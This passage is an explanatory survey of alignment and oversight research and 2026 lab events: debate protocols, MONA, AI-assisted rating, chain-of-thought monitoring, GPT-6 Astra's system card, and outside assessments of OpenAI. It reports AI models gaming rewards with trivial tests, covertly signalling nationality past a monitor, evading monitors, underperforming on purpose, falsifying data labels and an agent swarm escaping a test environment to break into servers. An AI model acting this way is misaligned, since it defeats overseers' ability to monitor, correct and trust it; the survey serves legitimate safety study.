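This is the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that even an opponent who knows there is a flaw can't locate it. Earlier experiments with debate also ran into it. An older protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in a form that people could check. For a large software change, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Much of the appeal of debate is that the judge has to look at only a small part of the argument, and requiring Alice to write out all of it gives that up.

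In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of them is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In each round, Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction and loses the same amount if she was wrong. Until the last round, the error is the gap between Bob's estimate and what his next answers imply, and human judgement decides the last round.

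In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability while stating that exactly one of them is false. He therefore remains certain that $x$ is not prime. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1. The tenth time she loses 0.9. If the debate always brings out the truth, her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

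Saying that 90% is too high does no better. Alice has hidden the flaw from herself as well, so she can't profit from it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always use a limited amount of extra computation to produce probabilities that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The limit includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so in practice Alice would have to split her argument into only a few subclaims at a time.

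The protocol can also cost an honest Alice the debate. If all ten claims are true, a dishonest Bob can still give each one 90% and insist that one is false. He is then slightly wrong about every part and completely wrong about the whole. The protocol guarantees that Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

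$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has $\rho = 10$. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If Alice splits her claim $d$ times, her guaranteed reward is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$.

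The protocol rejects a correct argument if Alice can't find a stable way to present it. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it would rule out many long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. The guarantees are also theorems about idealised debaters, not measurements of language models. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability wrongly, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

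### Approval without outcomes

Debate is meant to extend what an overseer can judge. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead try to keep a model within what its overseer already understands. They want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model combines several actions to earn a high reward for something the developers did not want, and no single action would have been enough.

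Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action $a_i$, taken in situation $s_i$, with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", counts only the immediate reward $r^I$ and the overseer's approval $r^A$:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

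Here $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The model can still learn long plans, but training favours only those whose steps make sense to the overseer. Anthropic listed a similar idea, process-oriented learning, among its research directions in 2023.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. In a made-up example, easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the program passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ignoring the discount, ordinary training adds the test score and the pass rate, so the easy tests earn 1.9 and the thorough ones 1.5. MONA counts only the test score, which is 0.9 for both,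 so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

As expected, the real model learned under ordinary training to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and its programs did badly on separate, better tests. Under MONA, with the same supervision, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

The same paper includes the loan experiment, in which a model conveyed applicants' nationality without the monitor detecting it, by describing some applicants more harshly. The MONA-trained model did not learn to do this. It scored about as well as it could have without knowing nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

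MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers, because the reward comes immediately. The method also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish the loan task and used the result as approval, the trained model again learned to convey nationality through its tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the MONA paper's simplest experiment and investigates how to construct approval without reintroducing ordinary reward hacking.

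MONA may also make models less capable. A MONA-trained Go program would probably never have played Move 37, because no expert would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for models whose strategies people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

### What happens when AI helps a human rater

Both methods still need someone who can judge a step or a final subclaim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this with AI assistance. Human raters checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual errors. An AI fact-checker with a search engine rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed.

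The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of the raters judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was correct on only 60.5%, while the raters were correct on 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

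They then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence helped most. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw only this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, because they trusted it too much. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with raters who saw only the evidence.

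The advantage disappeared with practice, as unaided raters had become much better by a later round and evidence no longer helped them significantly. In that round, showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall than giving them no help. Shah and Farquhar summarise the study as finding that such details can reduce overall accuracy. This is true of the later round, but the reduction in the earlier one was not statistically significant.

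Later studies had even more trouble combining people and AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining their judgements gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items from eight datasets, including tests for deception and unsafe plans. Panels of three raters were right on 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Choosing correctly between them every time would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The methods tested for choosing between them did slightly worse, on average, than using only the more accurate of the two.

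Assistance also made the raters' mistakes more like the AI's. Some raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues treat this as an observational comparison, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. A lab that measured only average accuracy would not notice that its overseers were correcting fewer of the AI's errors.

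### Why labs came to rely on written reasoning

A model's answer to a hard question is difficult to judge partly because the answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The chain of thought often does, but researchers had reason to distrust it. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that reasoning models don't always write down what influenced them. Shah and Farquhar recall that many people concluded from such findings that the chain of thought was effectively useless for monitoring.

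They disagreed, because a model's written reasoning tends to be misleading on easy tasks, where the model can answer without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before it writes a token. A model can name a capital city without working through any steps in writing, but for a sufficiently long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The same should apply to a complicated plan to sabotage a project or deceive an overseer. If a model needs the text to work out the plan, the text has to contain information about it.

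DeepMind tested this necessity argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, whose title states the result. Anthropic found similar evidence. When its researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its reasoning, the model performed as well as before. This suggests that the model did not rely on a code hidden in the exact wording, since paraphrasing should have destroyed it. In October 2025, Anthropic also reported that models could not reason about malicious tasks undetected when a monitor read both their reasoning and their outputs.

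In mid-2025, researchers from several organisations made the case for monitoring chains of thought in a position paper, *Chain-of-Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*. DeepMind's team co-wrote it, as did Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, according to Gizmodo. Shah and Farquhar say their own team's work helped create a tentative industry consensus that chains of thought are worth preserving.

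The word "fragile" in the title matters because the necessity argument shows only that the information must be in the text, not that a person can understand it. Models mostly reason in readable language because they learned from text people wrote, and further training could change that. The argument also applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. DeepMind developed a measure called *opaque serial depth* to estimate how far the argument still applies to a new architecture.

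### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed measurements of this change. In its main tests, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done, for example whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. The score combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

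TPR is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

When the monitor was given only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but remained in two tests. In these, a change the researchers made to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to that change.

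A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but not always for a reassuring reason. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily. Even when the monitor saw both reasoning and actions, its results were generally worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought in ways that could make it less useful to a monitor. Researchers can't easily test every reason a model might have to do this, so OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750–1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, researchers told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it described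 sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems while doing a coding task, for example by disabling monitoring. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that checked only its reasoning. It almost never got past a sensitive monitor that also checked its actions, though such a monitor would raise many false alarms in real use. Against OpenAI's actual monitoring system, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

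OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The necessity argument therefore still seems to hold, but for fewer tasks. Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks models can do without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer. Anthropic had also seen this ability improve in Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the most worrying results come from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had fewer flags when OpenAI excluded cases where either model wrote about a test, but that check depends on the written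 reasoning, so it is less reliable for a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

The cause is uncertain. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, but OpenAI is fairly confident that training did not directly reward the content of the reasoning to a significant extent. It also doubts that Astra's architecture is responsible. Astra's looped transformers pass activations through the same layers more than once, so they can do more computation before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that reading the chain of thought will probably stop serving its present purpose within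 a year.

### Turning to activations

OpenAI wants to find out whether it can reverse the change in future models, and is also studying monitors that read activations. It says it won't accept further losses beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. At Google DeepMind, preparing for models without readable reasoning has become a key goal of interpretability research. But Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on control, which tries to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, so interpretability will probably be only one part of what replaces readable reasoning.

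Its usefulness may depend on how soon that happens. The best-labelled examples of deception come from models that write down their intentions. If models stop doing that, activation monitors will become more necessary but harder to validate, so a lab that expects to lose readable reasoning has good reason to collect such examples first. Shah and Farquhar similarly say that a longer readable period would help developers build better control monitors.

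### Whether scalable oversight is in use

OpenAI has documented a monitoring system that covers all tool-using traffic in Astra's internal and external deployment. A model examines far more reasoning and actions than people could read, and the internal system alerts people who can stop the work. Such monitoring raises doubts about the statement in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

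OpenAI's monitor counts as scalable oversight if the term means any method that lets people or weaker AI systems supervise models on tasks the supervisors can't easily judge. It probably doesn't count if the term means a procedure such as debate, which is supposed to establish whether a difficult answer is correct, because the monitor looks for signs of misconduct. It might detect that Astra had disabled a safeguard without permission, but it isn't designed to find every subtle flaw in a program that Astra wrote in good faith.

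Shi and colleagues list Constitutional AI as a scalable oversight mechanism, and Anthropic has used it to train Claude, so by their list the statement is wrong. The statement is easier to defend if it refers only to debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, because none of the labs' publications discussed here describes using any of those three routinely in a product.

Informal AI review is also spreading. *Comprehension Audits* quotes an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" as saying that staff have little choice but to ask a second Astra to read the first one's output. This resembles what researchers proposed in 2018, but it lacks a protocol for showing when to trust the second model's judgement.

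### Automated alignment researchers

The automated researcher in OpenAI's 2023 plan was supposed to take over alignment work step by step. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one alignment problem. The problem, which Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI, was how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical. A month earlier it had introduced A3, an agent that corrects safety failures in language models with little human help.

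Weak-to-strong training is a convenient problem to automate because researchers can withhold the correct answers and calculate how much of the gap between the weak and strong models a new method closes. An agent can then try many ideas without anyone judging each one. Much of alignment research has no such score. Researchers must use judgement to decide whether a deception detector works, or whether findings from an experiment with a planted flaw apply to natural ones, and an agent's wrong answer could look as convincing as a right one.

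People can check this work only if they understand it, and some doubt that they still do. *Comprehension Audits* quotes OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, who writes that his colleagues are becoming less able and less willing to take real responsibility for research that models drive, and that he himself hardly reads raw code any more. The paper proposes that independent auditors select important research and have the people responsible explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, they would have to stop work that depends on that research until they can. They would not have to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour, since nobody in the industry understands these well enough.

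AI monitors also have weaknesses. In March 2025 Anthropic found that models could deliberately underperform in machine learning experiments and research decisions without simple AI monitors detecting it. When instructed, Astra can underperform on evaluations undetected, even by monitors built to catch this behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that sabotaged safety research would be hard to tell from honest failure by looking at actions alone.

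Outside testers found little unprompted sabotage by Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute found none in its test of safety research. In Apollo Research's simulated research task on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rate substantial evidence of alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated.

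Interpretability could help in two ways. DeepMind has built agents that compare a model before and after training and report how its behaviour has changed, and some of DeepMind's alignment projects already use them. If an automated researcher proposed a new training method, such a comparison might reveal side effects that the method's score doesn't measure. Human researchers could also examine the automated researcher's activations to find out whether it represented a bad experiment as sabotage or had made a mistake.

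This second use is much less developed. White-box evidence about Mythos 5's beliefs was inconclusive even after a long investigation. A detector for sabotaged research would need examples in which the model's intention is known. Many existing examples come from models that researchers told to cheat, and the activations of those models may differ from those of a model that cheats unprompted. The runs in which Apollo found false labels might be better examples, but only OpenAI has access to those models' activations.

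## 2026: alignment teams under production deadlines and outside scrutiny

In 2026 the alignment teams at all three labs spent more of their effort on models already in use, if only inside the company. Outside organisations asked for closer scrutiny of this work after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

### Google DeepMind works on Gemini itself

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AGI safety team left most of the work on current Gemini models to a separate group. In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar write that the team is "fully in the midgame" and focuses more on getting its work into production. It has added an area called Deep Alignment, whose researchers look for projects that should still help with later systems, then work with the Gemini teams to build the results into the product.

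The team had avoided such projects because they took a lot of effort and current models seemed a poor guide to future risks. It has changed its mind about the second reason. Shah and Farquhar think the systems that will substantially speed up AI research will probably be similar enough to today's models for alignment progress to carry over. Some properties may also persist from one generation to the next, as readable reasoning has so far. And if AI advances quickly, a near-future Gemini model might itself drive AI research, so it would need to be aligned.

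Deep Alignment has published work on post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In one study, the team concludes that Gemini's safety properties come largely from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example answers. In another, the team investigates why simply filtering those examples for safety doesn't work well. In a third, it trains models on artificial documents to give them good principles, much as Anthropic's researchers used documents to plant hidden flaws for auditors to find.

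In 2024, Shah and Farquhar's team did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities. Many teams across Google now share that work. Shah and Farquhar say Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. Later versions added harmful manipulation as a type of risk and a set of lower capability levels with lighter obligations. Their team also helped the research group Epoch develop a single measure of a model's overall capability, which can help Google decide which models most need assessing.

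Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with making Google start on protections well before it needed them. The early start mattered for the probes that detect misuse of Gemini, which were hard to introduce because they affect many parts of the software that runs the model. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally.

### Anthropic's two teams

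Anthropic still has separate teams for alignment and interpretability. According to the company's *Alignment* page, the alignment team develops training methods and data, including for Claude's persona. It also tests models and manages the risk of unexpected behaviour by changing the models and building safety structures around them. Anthropic describes the interpretability team's purpose in almost the same words as a year earlier, but that team now prioritises research that can affect safety soon.

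Anthropic's alignment page in November 2026 shows how much attention incidents now get. Two of its three featured articles are investigations of unintended behavior by Claude models, and the third is a theory of why training tends to produce human-like assistants. Anthropic lists 51 posts under alignment and 35 under interpretability, but posts vary too much in size for these counts to indicate staffing or computing power.

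Less information is available about labs outside these three. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and moved xAI, which received a failing grade, down from fourth to seventh. The grades are for whole companies, so they don't show how many people at Meta or xAI work on alignment, or what they work on.

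### OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team

After Superalignment closed, OpenAI published no alignment agenda that outsiders could follow. Its 2026 job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes one team that studies how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems. The team also builds oversight tools for immediate use, such as code review and a monitor for the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Projects typically last three to six months, with shorter sprints for deployment.

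The team also wants to train future models on what its monitors and human reviewers find, while keeping the monitors effective and independent. In the advertisement, OpenAI makes this familiar conflict part of the new researcher's job but doesn't explain how it would solve it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed problems with a model that could work on a task for a long time. This ability helped the model solve difficult open problems but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company suspended access, then used the failures to design new tests, improve the model's alignment over long tasks and add monitoring.

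That month OpenAI also revealed a much worse failure, in which a swarm of its agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

### Resignation and dismissals

On 8 October three OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that the company had fired them the week before. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentator credits Korbak and Balesni as lead authors of the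 2025 position paper on monitoring chains of thought.

Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he says he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

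OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI didn't give more detail about what they had done, though it said elsewhere that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

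Both sides therefore agree that contact with outside evaluators was part of the dispute. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was why OpenAI fired them, and nobody has published evidence that would settle either question. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outsiders, because employees can't tell exactly what they must avoid. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

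David Robinson resigned around the same time and publicly explained why, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes. Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. He wrote that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague who had worked on the safety of aircraft or reactors. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, agreed with the core of this criticism and said that practices that were adequate a year earlier no longer were.

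Robinson also wanted new science before anyone built much more capable systems. In an interview, he said the obstacle in alignment was that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort. Better procedures can reduce known kinds of accidents, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet, but developers can't use them to determine whether a model will behave well when nobody is checking.

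### Four outside assessors

Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI then published its own principles for outside assessment, which include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

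On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which test models for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, the interpretability company that employs Nick Cammarata. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued the company the same week, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

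The four agreements differ a good deal. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms for all four, and two of the assessors published further details, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Assignment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
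| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, earlier transcripts, safety documents | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
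| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour | The internals of OpenAI's models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. It has divided its question into four claims that OpenAI would like to be able to make: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. Subversion here means a model trying to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on it. The claim about monitoring depends heavily on the chain of thought, which OpenAI's measurements had shown to be less informative in GPT-6 Astra.

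OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

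Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and a longer assessment may follow in 2027. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends. If OpenAI turns down a request for more access, Transluce will report that publicly.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared during internal use, so if Transluce found something similar, OpenAI's board might learn of it but the public might not. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee.

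### How far the access falls short

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics made the same point about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Informal conversations matter because an assessor who doesn't know about a problem can't ask for the documents that describe it. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

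Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standard yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

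This reply describes real access, but it doesn't meet the original promise, and OpenAI concedes this in METR's case. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI calls METR's assignment "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR will set its own priorities within one training run, and a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors still depends on an agreement about its scope. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators. He still thinks the assessments are worthwhile and that OpenAI chose credible partners.

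The Hugging Face investigation shows why time matters as much as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers spent six days on site in total. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI. There was so much material that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, complained that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers had to rely on AI work they couldn't fully check, which is the problem scalable oversight is supposed to solve. Giving them an employee's access would have given them even more records to read.

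### Goodfire as assessor and business partner

Only Goodfire's assignment centres on what happens inside OpenAI's models. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to follow models during training and look for problems that other monitors may miss. Goodfire calls this work model forensics, the term DeepMind uses for its investigations of suspicious behaviour.

News also emerged on the day of the announcement that the two companies had discussed an acquisition. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman took part in the talks. He was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. That research includes the disputed claim that most neurons already have one main function.

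According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 that relays the story, OpenAI approached Goodfire several times over the summer. OpenAI was investigating its own incidents at the time and wanted to understand its models better. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation of $1.25 billion, or working with it in some other way. The talks did not lead to a purchase because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

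Turning down such an offer suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but mainly the commercial kind. A company that wants to sell to OpenAI, or that OpenAI might try to buy again, has a reason not to embarrass it. Goodfire also has a reason to be thorough, since other labs won't pay for tools that miss serious problems. It also has ties to Anthropic, which invested $1 million in it in 2025.

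Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the results. A contractor can still make a model safer, but the public should give less weight to a favourable verdict from Goodfire than to one from an assessor that is neither paid nor hoping to make a sale. Goodfire also helps to correct the behaviour it finds, so its tools would not be an independent check on the correction.

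If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have employed and directly controlled Goodfire's interpretability researchers, and other developers might have lost a supplier. As a separate company, Goodfire can publish some of what it learns. A convincing case in which it catches a problem that OpenAI's text-based monitors missed would be better evidence for Goodfire's methods than the percentage of neurons it can label.

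### Does urgent work displace long-term research?

Teams that investigate incidents and meet release dates have less time for questions that might take years to answer, as a member of DeepMind's safety team warned in 2024. OpenAI's three-to-six-month projects also leave little room for research like Anthropic's, which took years of work to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A series of short projects could do the same work, but a manager would have to approve each one, often when more urgent work needed staff.

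The best reply is that researchers learn things from current models that they could not have worked out in advance. OpenAI's existing tests missed failures that appeared once staff used its long-running model. At DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the test as one of strategic ability rather than alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved better when it recognised a test. An evaluator who assumed that recognising a test always makes a model look safer would have misread Gemini's results.

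Working closely with a product also helps researchers build more realistic tests. DeepMind now bases some of its honeypots on real situations from deployment, which makes them harder for a model to recognise as tests. Shah and Farquhar expect these to catch early attempts at scheming, though probably not a very competent schemer.

However, the Gemini result is also a reason not to rely too much on current models. If two companies' models react to tests in opposite ways, researchers can't assume that a finding about today's Gemini will apply to a much more capable successor. In arguing for Deep Alignment, DeepMind claims only that the lessons should carry over to systems that can substantially speed up AI research. Aligning anything far beyond those systems would still depend either on separate long-term research or on those systems doing that research, as OpenAI bet in 2023.

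So far, the labs have not dropped long-term work altogether. DeepMind's oversight researchers still work mainly on debate. Another DeepMind group has proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a model of its world, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team also kept some basic research when it changed its priorities. But none of the labs has published how many people work on each project.

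Some long-term research could move to universities and nonprofits, which don't have release dates. DeepMind's team has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years and released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open Gemma 3 models. Outside researchers can study questions that open models are suited to, but not the incidents of 2026, because the transcripts and activations mostly remain inside the labs. Those incidents are also valuable for long-term research because they are rare examples of serious misbehaviour that nobody planted. The labs' own teams are best placed to study them, but only if they have time left after fixing the immediate problem.
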